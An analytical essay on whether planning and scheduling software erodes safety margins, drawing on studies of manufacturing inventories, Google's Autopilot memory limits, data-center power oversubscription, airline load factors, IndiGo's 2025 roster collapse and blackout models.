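A few individuals with the margin might survive a rare shock and repopulate. If none did, the lineage would end. Living species descend from lineages that happened to survive such shocks, so their buffers probably make selection look better at preparing for rare events than it is.

A new shock can't have affected which variants survived in the past. Existing reserves may still help, as large lungs help with any condition that reduces the oxygen supply, but the new shock had no influence on how large those reserves evolved to be. A human planner can imagine a disaster that has never happened and pay to prepare for it.

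## What planning software did to inventories

Human planners can prepare for a disaster that has never happened, but many now leave stock decisions to software. If that software uses up any margin its objective doesn't protect, stocks should have fallen as it spread, and the companies that adopted it should have cut theirs the most. Both predictions are hard to check well, because companies often change suppliers and targets when they adopt new software.

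### Which stocks fell

In *Have U.S. Manufacturing Inventories Really Decreased?*, Rajagopalan and Malhotra (2001) tracked inventories of raw materials, work in process (goods partway through the factory), and finished goods in 20 American industries from 1961 to 1994. Raw materials and work in process fell in most of the industries, but finished goods showed no significant trend in more than half. For manufacturing as a whole, all three fell. None fell faster after 1980 than before, even though companies began pushing hard to reduce inventories in the early 1980s. The decline was already under way, so software that firms installed in the 1980s and 1990s can't explain it.

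Chen, Frank and Wu (2005), in *What Actually Happened to the Inventories of American Companies*, found that the median publicly traded manufacturer cut its inventory from 96 days of stock to 81 between 1981 and 2000. Work in process fell by about 6 percent a year, or more than two-thirds over the 19 years. Finished goods inventory did not decline.

Work in process can shrink without anyone deciding to cut a buffer. If a factory makes 100 units a day and each unit takes ten days to finish, 1,000 units are in process at any time. If the factory cuts that time to five days, only 500 are. This also removes some protection, since later machines have less to work on when an earlier one breaks down. But manufacturers kept the stock that protects their customers most directly, as one would expect if their objectives included lost sales.

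Merchants also hold finished goods, and their stocks did fall. Chen, Frank and Wu (2007), in *US retail and wholesale inventory performance from 1981 to 2004*, found that the median wholesaler's stock fell by a third, from 73 days to 49. Retailers' stocks began to fall only in about 1995.

### Why stocks rose again after 2005

Carreras-Valle (2024) reports in *Increasing Inventories* that American manufacturers' stocks fell from a month and 20 days of sales in 1992 to a month and four days at the end of 2005, then rose by 12 days by the end of 2019. All three kinds of stock rose, and manufacturers in Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea went through a similar reversal. Information technology kept improving throughout this period, so better tools do not always reduce stocks.

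Carreras-Valle argues that inventories rose again because firms bought more of their inputs from far away. The foreign share of inputs rose from 13.3 percent in 1997 to 16.5 percent in 2018, mostly because of China, and shipping from China takes about a month. A firm that waits a month for parts needs enough stock to cover changes in demand during that month, and late ships add to the uncertainty. In Carreras-Valle's model, better transport and computing steadily reduce stocks of domestic inputs, while cheap foreign inputs raise stocks of foreign ones. The model accounts for half of the earlier fall in inventories and 81 percent of the later rise.

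The 81 percent depends heavily on how the model is built. Horwich (2022), in the Minneapolis Fed article *Death to inventories! (Long live inventories.)*, described an earlier version that explained only 34 percent of the rise. But separate evidence also links imports to stock, since an industry that uses 10 percent more foreign inputs holds about 7 percent more stock of inputs.

The extra stock did not necessarily widen firms' margins. Suppose one factory has 34 days of parts and a supplier five days away, while another has 46 days of parts and a supplier 30 days away. If each loses a shipment and reorders at once, the first has 29 days to spare and the second has 16. In Carreras-Valle's model, global sourcing made output and prices more volatile even after firms added stock.

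After 2018, American manufacturers shifted some of their purchases from China to nearer countries, yet their stocks kept rising. *The Cost of Delivery Delays* (Carreras-Valle and Ferrari, 2025) attributes the rise to longer and more frequent delays, and estimates that the average delay in import shipping grew by 21 days between 2018 and 2024. The paper inferred the delays from the inventories themselves, so the estimate can't independently prove that delays caused the rise, though it matches the delivery times that firms reported.

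### From the pandemic to 2026

Economists usually track stock with the inventory-to-sales ratio, which divides the value of stock by a month's sales. For all American businesses, the ratio reached a low of 1.26 in November 2021, according to Haver Analytics' *U.S. Business Inventories Continue to Rise*. Retailers' ratio had fallen to 1.09 that June. The Richmond Fed (2021) reported that manufacturers were holding more materials than before the pandemic but fewer finished goods relative to sales.

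Customers were buying more while deliveries ran late, so firms were using up their buffers as intended. These low figures therefore don't mean that planners had suddenly cut the buffers. A single month's ratio can be equally low whether an optimizer or a shock reduced inventories.

By August 2022 the ratio was back to 1.33. In *What Is the Natural Level of Inventories?*, Anderson, Lubik and Robino (2025) estimated the level to which stocks tend to return after temporary shocks, and found no major structural difference between the years before and after the pandemic. If the shortages led firms to hold more stock, the increase was too small or too brief to show up in the estimates.

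The ratio of inventories to sales was 1.33 again in September 2026, down from 1.42 a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Trade Sales Outpace Business Inventory Growth in September* (2026). It fell because sales grew by 12.5 percent over the year, while the value of inventories grew by 5.1 percent. Neither growth figure is adjusted for price changes.

Manufacturers' inventory-to-sales ratio fell from about 1.8 between the 1950s and the 1970s to 1.2 by the mid-2000s, according to the Richmond Fed (2025). By March 2026 it had risen to 1.51 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Manufacturing and Trade Inventories and Sales, March 2026*, 2026), reversing roughly half of the decline. These national figures combine the effects of software with those of trade, demand and prices, so studies of individual firms are a better guide to what the software did.

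### Companies that installed planning systems

Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems keep a company's orders, production and accounts in one shared set of records. Supply-chain systems plan purchases, production and deliveries. Hendricks, Singhal and Stratman (2007) examined 186 announcements of ERP installations and 140 of supply-chain system installations. Firms with supply-chain systems became more profitable, and their shares did well. Firms with ERP became somewhat more profitable, but their share returns did not improve.

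Neither measure shows whether inventories rose or fell. A company can become more profitable by holding less inventory, or by holding more of the right goods and losing fewer sales.

Dehning, Richardson and Zmud (2007), in *The financial performance effects of IT-based supply chain management systems*, studied 123 manufacturers that adopted supply-chain systems. They compared each firm in the year before adoption with the same firm in each of the two years after, and subtracted the typical change in its industry. Inventory turnover, the number of times a year a firm sells through its stock, rose. Market share rose too, so turnover may have improved partly because firms sold more from the same stock. The gain in market share also faintly suggests that customers weren't suffering from shortages, but the researchers did not measure service directly.

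The University of Arkansas' *Reducing Expenses, Increasing Profits* reports that the improvements appeared mainly in purchasing and distribution, with little change in manufacturing. But in Chen and colleagues' data, the stock that fell most was work in process, which sits inside the factory. Supply-chain software therefore probably did not cause the largest decline. Just-in-time production, in which parts arrive shortly before workers need them, is a more likely cause.

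Before-and-after studies also have trouble separating the effect of the software from the effect of the kind of firm that buys it. Fierce competition might lead a company both to buy computers and to trim its stock, even if the computers had no effect on the stock. Lai, Xu and Zhu (2009) addressed this problem in *Does IT Really Reduce Inventory?*, a preliminary paper on 1,052 firms. In a simple comparison, a firm with twice as much computer hardware held about 2 percent less stock, a small difference in the usual direction. When they looked only at differences in computing that they could trace to outside influences, such as executives' ages and college majors, the average effect on stock was no longer statistically significant.

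This method assumes that an executive's degree affects inventory only through computing. An executive with a degree in statistics might reduce inventory without buying any computers. Lai and colleagues found no sign of this in their tests, but such tests can't rule it out.

The average also combined opposite effects, since computing reduced stock at manufacturers but increased it at retailers. Retailers with more computing grew faster, and growing firms need more goods. After Lai and colleagues controlled for growth, computing was associated with less stock at retailers too. So a planning system may reduce the stock a company needs at a given size but also help the company grow, which increases the stock it needs.

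Vendors usually promise that ERP software will improve performance. To check their claims, Wieder, Booth and colleagues (2006) surveyed companies with and without ERP for *The Impact of ERP-Systems on Firm and Business Process Performance* and found no significant difference in performance.

### The tool and the target

Companies that install planning software often change their service targets at the same time. Suppose a warehouse waits nine days for deliveries, and a new program reduces the typical error in its daily demand forecast from 100 units to 80. The safety-stock formula then gives these buffers for three service targets:

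| Program | 90 percent service | 95 percent service | 98 percent service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 384 units | 494 units | 616 units |
| New | 308 units | 395 units | 493 units |

If the managers keep a 95 percent target, the new program cuts the buffer by 20 percent. If they lower the target to 90 percent, the buffer falls by 38 percent. Anyone who compares stock before and after will then credit the program with nearly twice its real effect. If they raise the target to 98 percent, the buffer barely changes and the program seems to have done nothing.

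The adoption studies measure stock but don't record service targets, so they can't show whether a fall in stock came from a better optimizer or from an objective that gave less weight to avoiding shortages. A fair comparison has to keep the service target fixed and change only the software.

A student project at the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics changed how a company calculated its stock while keeping the target for finished goods at 95 percent. The new method needed 8 percent less finished stock and 11 percent less stock overall, including materials. The method included pooling the uncertainty of products that use the same materials, much as a wholesaler can pool the stock of several retailers.

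This is good evidence that a better tool can reduce a buffer without a change in the target. But the effect was modest, and the project compared calculated requirements over 12 weeks, so it didn't test how either policy would perform in a long stoppage.

### Planning several stocking points together

A program can save much more when it plans a whole chain of stocking points instead of one. *Inventory Optimization at Procter & Gamble* (Farasyn, Humair and colleagues, 2011) describes how the consumer-goods company first used spreadsheets to set the stock at each stage of a supply chain separately. For its more complex chains, the company then installed software that minimizes inventory cost across all stages at once.

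An invented example shows where the savings come from. A factory takes nine days to make a batch, and delivery to a warehouse takes another four. The warehouse's daily forecast error is 100 units, and the target is 95 percent service. If the two plan separately, the factory holds 494 units so that it can ship at once, and the warehouse holds 329 to cover the four days of delivery, 823 in total. A program that plans both stages together might leave the factory with no stock and have the warehouse cover all 13 days. High and low days partly cancel over the longer period, so the warehouse needs only 593 units, 28 percent less. If stock were much cheaper to keep at the factory, the program might leave it there.

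Customers get about the same service under both plans. But if the warehouse burns down, the spreadsheets' plan leaves 494 units at the factory and the planning software's plan leaves none. The factory's stock was an unprotected margin because the service target counted only customers' orders on ordinary days. The spreadsheets kept that stock because they calculated each stage separately. In this case, the more powerful optimizer used up a margin that the weaker one had left, with the same service target.

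The same program would keep some stock at the factory if the managers required the supply chain to withstand the loss of either site. The managers would have to think of that requirement themselves, because the spreadsheets had met part of it by accident.

Procter & Gamble reported $1.5 billion in cash savings from a coordinated effort by its planners in 2009, which planning software supported. It is unclear how much of the savings came from the software, because the planners were trying to reduce inventory at the same time and the company had no comparison group.

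### Software that learns what to order

Amazon has run a better-controlled comparison, described in *Deep Inventory Management* (2022). Dhruv Madeka and co-authors built a simulator from records of past demand and deliveries, then trained a neural network in it to place the orders that earned the most. In a trial on real products, the learned policy held about 12 percent less stock than Amazon's existing one, with no statistically significant loss of revenue.

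Revenue is a reasonable proxy for service here because empty shelves lose sales. Both policies served broadly the same commercial purpose, so the tool probably caused most of the reduction. The result fits the view that better optimization removes stock that wasn't worth holding. It provides little evidence about rare stoppages, because a simulator that replays past records doesn't reward preparing for anything worse than those records contain, and a trial can show only the losses that occur while it runs.

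In Vending-Bench, a more recent experiment that Andon Labs published in 2025, a general-purpose language model manages a simulated vending machine. It orders goods by email, fills the machine and sets the prices. The best models made money on average, but all of them had runs that went badly wrong, sometimes because the model misread delivery dates or failed to keep track of its orders. Sales could then stop long before the simulation ended.

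In Anthropic's Project Vend that same year, the company's model Claude ran a small shop in its office and overstocked, buying a large number of metal cubes and selling them at a loss. The agents' understocking in some cases and overstocking in others were mistakes by models now well out of date, and they are poor evidence about what a capable optimizer would do with a buffer.

Vending-Bench's scoring rules may be more informative than its results. The original version counted unsold goods at their wholesale price, so an agent lost little by holding extra stock. Its successor, Vending-Bench 2, counts only the money in the bank after a simulated year. Goods left on the final day are worth nothing, so a good planner should let its stock run out as that day approaches. The change in scoring could therefore change how much spare stock the same agent keeps.

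### Did leaner firms lose more?

Low inventories make a firm fragile only if they make disruptions more damaging. The most direct evidence that leaner firms lose more comes from a 2009 study by Kevin Hendricks, Vinod Singhal and Rongrong Zhang of 307 supply-chain disruptions that listed companies announced between 1987 and 1998. Share prices fell less at companies with more slack in their supply chains. But share prices reflect the damage investors expected, and companies choose their own slack, so those with more of it may also have been better prepared in other ways.

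Spare inventory also has to justify its cost in years without a disruption. Chen and colleagues compared manufacturers' inventories with their long-term share returns between 1981 and 2000. Companies with unusually large inventories had poor returns, those with slightly below-average inventories had good returns, and the very leanest had only ordinary ones. The leanest should have had the best returns if cutting inventory always helped, and worse than ordinary returns if it usually led to ruin. The pattern suggests that many firms were right to cut inventory and that some cut too far, although badly run companies may also accumulate goods they can't sell.

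The pandemic was a much larger shock than either study covered. American firms entered it with more stock than they had held in 2005, having added inventory for about 15 years to cope with slow and unreliable shipping from China. Carreras-Valle told Horwich that firms had prepared for the level of risk they expected, and that preparing for the worst case would have been "incredibly costly". The added stock probably reduced the initial impact. But delays grew from days to weeks while demand surged, and many firms ran out of goods or raised their prices.

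## What automated scheduling did to spare capacity

Companies can't save an idle hour of computer time or an empty seat on a departing plane for later, as they can with goods. To keep a buffer, they have to leave some capacity unused every day, which makes it an obvious target for anyone trying to cut costs.

### Memory limits at Google

Google's data centers run many programs, which Google calls jobs, on each machine. A job usually consists of many identical tasks, each with a memory limit. The system may kill a task that exceeds its limit, so engineers who set limits by hand request far more memory than their jobs normally need.

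In *Autopilot*, Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020) describe software that sets the limits automatically. They compared four groups of 5,000 jobs over a month. Under a hard limit, the system kills a task as soon as it exceeds its memory allowance, while a soft limit lets the task exceed it until the machine itself runs short. They counted a day as bad for a job if memory shortages killed at least five of its tasks or a seventh of them, whichever was more.

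| Who sets the limit | Share of the limit unused | Bad days, all jobs | Kills per task per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, hard limit | 60 percent | 807 | 0.069 |
| Engineers, soft limit | 46 percent | 994 | 0.019 |
| Autopilot, simple version | 31 percent | 131 | 0.002 |
| Autopilot, learning version | 23 percent | 98 | 0.013 |

The paper's main results, a fall in slack from 46 to 23 percent and a tenfold drop in badly affected jobs, both compare the learning version with soft limits set by hand. In the same comparison, the rate at which tasks were killed fell by only about a third. The learning version is designed to allow an occasional kill in jobs whose remaining tasks can take over the work.

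The simple version of Autopilot looks at a job's recent memory use, takes the peak or a high percentile, and adds 10 to 15 percent. The learning version picks the limit L that minimizes

a × overruns(L) + b × underruns(L) + c × change(L)

Overruns count how often recent use was above L, underruns count how often it was below, and the last term discourages frequent changes. The software runs many variants of this rule, which differ in how quickly they discount old records and how much margin they add. For each job, it uses the variant that would have worked best in the past. The weights a and b roughly reflect the money lost when a job runs short and the cost of the machines, so the objective both protects and penalizes some slack.

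Autopilot could reduce both slack and failures because much of the old slack belonged to jobs that didn't need it. Engineers changed the limits of 10,000 jobs only 334 times in a month, while Autopilot changed them several hundred times as often. In an invented example, two jobs each have a fixed limit of 100 gigabytes. One always uses 20, and the other grows from 80 to 110. The second job fails even though the first has 80 gigabytes to spare. If Autopilot sets the limits at 23 and 121, neither fails, and together they reserve 144 gigabytes instead of 200. Engineers could also be slow to respond. When one manually managed job began to run out of memory at about 17:30, an engineer didn't manage to raise its limit until 19:30.

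The four groups may have differed in other ways, since engineers may keep manual control of jobs whose memory use is erratic. Rzadca and colleagues therefore also followed 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot. Average slack fell from 75 to 20 percent, and the total number of days on which a job lost any task to memory shortage fell from 348 to 48 a month. Nearly all these jobs also moved from hard to soft limits when they switched, which could explain part of the improvement. The table's comparison of jobs with soft limits avoids that problem, so the two results together are good evidence that Autopilot reduced failures.

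### Failures that an ordinary month doesn't contain

Counting killed tasks over a month or two reveals little about rare events that affect many jobs at once. Autopilot considers each job separately. If a whole cluster of machines fails and its traffic moves elsewhere, thousands of jobs may need extra memory within minutes. Generous manual limits would have covered some of that surge by accident. Autopilot users can request enough room to take over a failed cluster's load, but they have to anticipate the need themselves.

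Whether Google became more fragile depends on what it did with the memory it saved. The 500 jobs went from wasting 1,870 machines' worth of memory to wasting 162. If Google had kept the other 1,708 machines idle, they would have been a better buffer than the wasted memory was, because any job could have used them. But Rzadca and colleagues describe the benefit as extra capacity and slower expansion, which suggests that Google used much of the saving to run more work or buy fewer machines.

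Other software then reduced the slack that remained. In *Borg*, Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues (2020) found that Google had increased its overcommitment, the practice of promising a machine's jobs more resources in total than the machine has. In *Take it to the Limit*, Bashir, Deng and colleagues (2021) predicted each machine's peak use, which is usually lower than the sum of its tasks' limits because tasks seldom peak together. Their method added 10 to 16 percent to usable processor capacity, but it stops working well when all the tasks need more at once.

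Google had already tried to get its engineers to use less by charging teams for the resources they reserved and giving them quotas. This had little effect because a shortage hurt a team far more than a smaller reservation helped it. The slack disappeared once a tool could remove it without causing more shortages. Google built the tool to save money, but it had wanted to save money before the tool existed.

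### Connecting more servers than the power supply can feed

Data centers also keep spare electrical capacity, because a circuit breaker may cut off the servers if they draw too much power. Servers rarely all peak together, so operators can install more of them than the supply could support at full power, a practice called power oversubscription. When demand approaches the limit, software slows the less urgent work.

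*A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026) reports that a system of this kind let Google increase oversubscription by 9 to 25 percent. At Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, software learned which customers' programs could tolerate being slowed, and the safe level of oversubscription rose from about 6 to about 12 percent. Azure's operators already had a reason to use the full power supply, and better prediction gave them a way to do it, so the tool caused most of this reduction in slack.

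The amount of spare power depends on the work. According to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), training AI models leaves only about 3 percent of the power supply unused at the peak, because the chips work in step. Answering users' requests leaves about 21 percent. A control system called POLCA raised effective capacity for answering requests by about 30 percent with little slowing. The unused 21 percent could power only about 27 percent more servers, so a 30 percent gain leaves almost no power unused at the peak. If the operator later used the same servers for training, their peaks would coincide and POLCA would have to slow them much more.

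*Lit Silicon* (2025) reports that oversubscription is widespread in data centers. A newer method can find slack inside a single chip. While a language model writes its answer, memory speed often limits the chip, which then draws less power than it could. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) caps the chip's power during this stage, so planners know the most it will draw and can promise the rest to other equipment. Like the workshop's 30 spare parts, the unused power had no value to the plan until someone found another use for it. The experiments covered only two models on one server, and the requests did not arrive in the pattern that real users' requests would.

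Power caps slow service to avoid a possible outage, which is usually worthwhile. But they also leave the operator less able to respond to other emergencies. If a cooling system fails on an afternoon when the software is already slowing every job that can wait, the operator has to slow urgent jobs too.

### Fuller planes

American airlines filled about 60 percent of their seats in the late 1970s and well over 80 percent by the late 2010s. One reason was revenue management, software that forecasts demand and decides how many seats to sell at each price. In the simplest case, an airline with x seats left should sell one at a discount only if

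discount fare ≥ full fare × P(full-fare demand ≥ x)

If the discount fare is $100 and the full fare is $300, the airline holds back a seat from discount sale as long as the chance of selling it at full fare is above one in three. The program therefore keeps some seats open for weeks because a late customer might pay full fare, but its objective assigns no value to a seat that is empty at takeoff.

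Empty airline seats were a buffer for passengers whose flights were cancelled. Suppose every plane on a route has 150 seats. At 60 percent full, a cancelled flight strands 90 people and each later flight has 60 free seats, so rebooking them takes two flights. At 84 percent full, it strands 126 people and each later flight has only 24 free seats, so rebooking them takes six. The ticket price doesn't include the value of those empty seats to passengers on other flights.

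The rise in the share of seats filled doesn't show how much the software contributed. In 1978 the United States began to let airlines set their own fares and routes, so they could cut prices to fill seats and faced strong competitive pressure to do so. Revenue management software spread so soon after this change in incentives that a national average can't separate the two effects.

### Delays that spread through a schedule

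A plane usually makes several flights a day, so a late arrival delays its next departure unless the schedule includes spare time on the ground. Suppose a plane makes five flights, and one of them, equally likely to be any of the five, starts 40 minutes late. Without spare time, the later flights are delayed by a total of 80 minutes on average. The airline can add 40 minutes of spare time to the schedule and must decide where to put it.

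| Where the 40 minutes go | Average delay passed on to later flights |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 80 minutes |
| All before the last flight | 48 minutes |
| Ten minutes before each later flight | 40 minutes |
| All before the third flight | 32 minutes |

Spare time late in the day can absorb delays from many earlier flights but protects few later ones, while spare time early in the day does the opposite. A robust schedule puts spare time where it prevents the most delay overall. An optimizer that counts only the hours planes spend in the air would remove all 40 minutes of spare time. One that also counts delays would keep those minutes if they were worth the cost, and would place them better than a planner who spread them evenly.

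Crew rosters also need buffers. India's largest airline, IndiGo, cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852 between 3 and 5 December 2025, according to Firstpost. Business Standard's *DGCA committee submits report on IndiGo flight disruption in early December* attributes the disruption to stricter rules on pilots' rest and duty hours, which the airline's rosters couldn't accommodate. The aviation regulator's inquiry blamed "an overriding focus on maximising utilisation of crew, aircraft, and network resources", as quoted by Scroll.in, and found that this had significantly reduced the buffers in the rosters.

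IndiGo's case is mainly evidence that slack disappeared because managers wanted high utilization. The inquiry listed deficient software support among the causes of the disruption, but it attributed the thin buffers to the focus on utilization. The case is a poor example of an unmodeled contingency, because the Parliament of India heard that the regulator had phased in the rules from July and November 2025 and that IndiGo had promised to comply. The authorities responded by changing the constraints and the rewards. They ordered the airline to add reserve crews, and InterGlobe Aviation's *Disclosure under Regulation 30* (2026), a filing by IndiGo's parent company, lists penalties of 222 million rupees and a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees that the regulator will release as it verifies reforms.

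### Power lines and better measurements

A power line's capacity depends on the weather, because lines sag when they get hot. Grid operators have traditionally used fixed ratings that assume a hot day with little wind. On a cool, windy day, a line rated at 100 megawatts might safely carry 120, which leaves an accidental margin of 20. With sensors and local forecasts, operators can use that margin. They can also identify the occasional day when the true limit is below 100 and the fixed rating is unsafe, so better information adds a margin on those days.

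Operators have always had a reason to send more cheap power, so the scheduling tool removes the spare capacity that was left by accident. The N-1 rule still reserves enough capacity for the loss of any one line, but the extra 20 megawatts might have helped when two lines failed together.

### A grid that returns to the edge

Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, suggest why grids might operate near their limits even without better tools. One of their models has 1,000 identical components, each of which fails when its load exceeds 1. Every failure adds 0.0004 to the load on each of the others. When the average load is 0.6, each failure causes an average of 0.5 more, and cascades soon die out. That average rises to one at a load of 0.8 and two at 0.9, where a small disturbance has an 80 percent chance of bringing down all 1,000 components.

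The critical point in this model is an average load of 0.8. Near it, blackout sizes follow a power law, so large blackouts are rare but much more common than if failures were independent. North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998 roughly fit this pattern.

Dobson and colleagues then add slow changes in demand and capacity. Demand grows by about 2 percent a year, and operators meet it at the lowest cost, which erodes the margins. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the parts that failed. A grid well below the critical point has few blackouts, so loading it more heavily saves money, while a grid well above it has so many that upgrades bring the load back down relative to capacity. In simulations, these changes push the grid toward the critical point. An upgrade that at first makes blackouts less frequent can eventually make large ones more frequent, plausibly because small blackouts prompt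 many of the repairs that restore margins.

The operators in this model dispatch power with a standard linear program. Margins shrink because demand rises and spare capacity is expensive. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of economic pressure removing slack without any gain in optimization power.

The evidence that real grids behave like this is disputed. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* examined 19 years of North American blackouts and questioned the explanation. Dobson and colleagues themselves describe a rival account based on Carlson and Doyle's model, in which engineers distribute limited protection as well as they can and power laws result from the design. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) notes that other simulations produce either very small or very large blackouts, and finds that the pattern depends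 on how much overload lines tolerate and how overloaded lines fail. A power law in the records is therefore weak evidence that a grid has drifted to a critical point.

Even if power grids do drift toward a critical point, policy may be able to stop them. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) simulates a grid with growing demand and tests whether maintenance strategies can suppress large blackouts by moving the grid away from that point. Dobson and colleagues caution that operating near the critical point may be worth the risk, since carrying more power has economic benefits.

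### The law of stretched systems

In *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, the accident researcher Woods (2002) proposes the law of stretched systems, which holds that every system operates at its capacity and that people exploit any improvement "to achieve a new intensity and tempo of activity". Woods later developed the idea with Erik Hollnagel, and credits earlier versions to Jens Rasmussen and Larry Hirschhorn. In one of Woods's examples, designers meant military equipment to make operators' work easier, but commanders used it to demand more of them.

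*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how the loss of safety margins could lead to accidents. Managers press for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, so both push work toward the boundary of safe performance. Hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection, and breaching one has no visible effect, so the layers decay unnoticed. Before a ferry capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, the people responsible for its design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each made decisions to save time or money, and the combined effect was to make the ferry unstable. Rasmussen also warns that people may adapt to a wider safety margin by using it up.

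*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces this drift in a simulation. The result shows that the account is coherent, but the simulation assumes the pressures that cause the drift, so it can't establish how common those pressures are.

In *Going solid*, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) found similar behavior in hospitals, where modern management and information systems had removed the spare beds that once absorbed surges. In one case, a patient couldn't leave the operating room because the recovery room was full. A patient there was waiting for an intensive care bed, whose occupant was waiting for a ward bed, whose occupant was waiting for a relative to drive him home. The hospital ran like this for about five weeks. Cook and Rasmussen acknowledge that a full hospital may also be better off financially, because it spreads its fixed costs over more patients.

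### How well the law fits

Taken literally, the law is false. Before Autopilot, Google's jobs left about half of their memory unused even though teams paid for it, so they weren't operating at capacity. Autopilot's gains didn't all go into running the system closer to capacity, because bad days also became much rarer. Manufacturers' inventories are another exception, since they rose after 2005 while information technology kept improving.

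A weaker version of the law, that people often use an improvement to run a system harder, fits much of the evidence. It fits data-center power best, where better prediction and control let operators connect more servers to the same supply. Airlines filled more seats after they adopted revenue management, but competition could have caused this. The use of line sensors on power grids fits the law, but Dobson and colleagues' grid model doesn't depend on any improvement in tools.

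Rasmussen's drift explains IndiGo better than the law does, because pressure for high utilization had already thinned the rosters when the new rest rules moved the boundary. The blackout model also resembles this drift, but it includes an opposing force, since blackouts are obvious and lead engineers to restore some of the margin. A backup that decays unnoticed prompts no such response.

Rasmussen prefers to make the boundary visible and help people learn to work near it, since this may be safer than a large margin that erodes unpredictably under pressure. Autopilot is good evidence for this for memory. It tracks each job's use in five-minute intervals, and its jobs had far fewer bad days with half the slack. But it measures only how close each job is to one kind of failure. An operator would have to measure separately how close the whole fleet would be to running out of capacity after losing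 a cluster, for instance by shutting one down on purpose.
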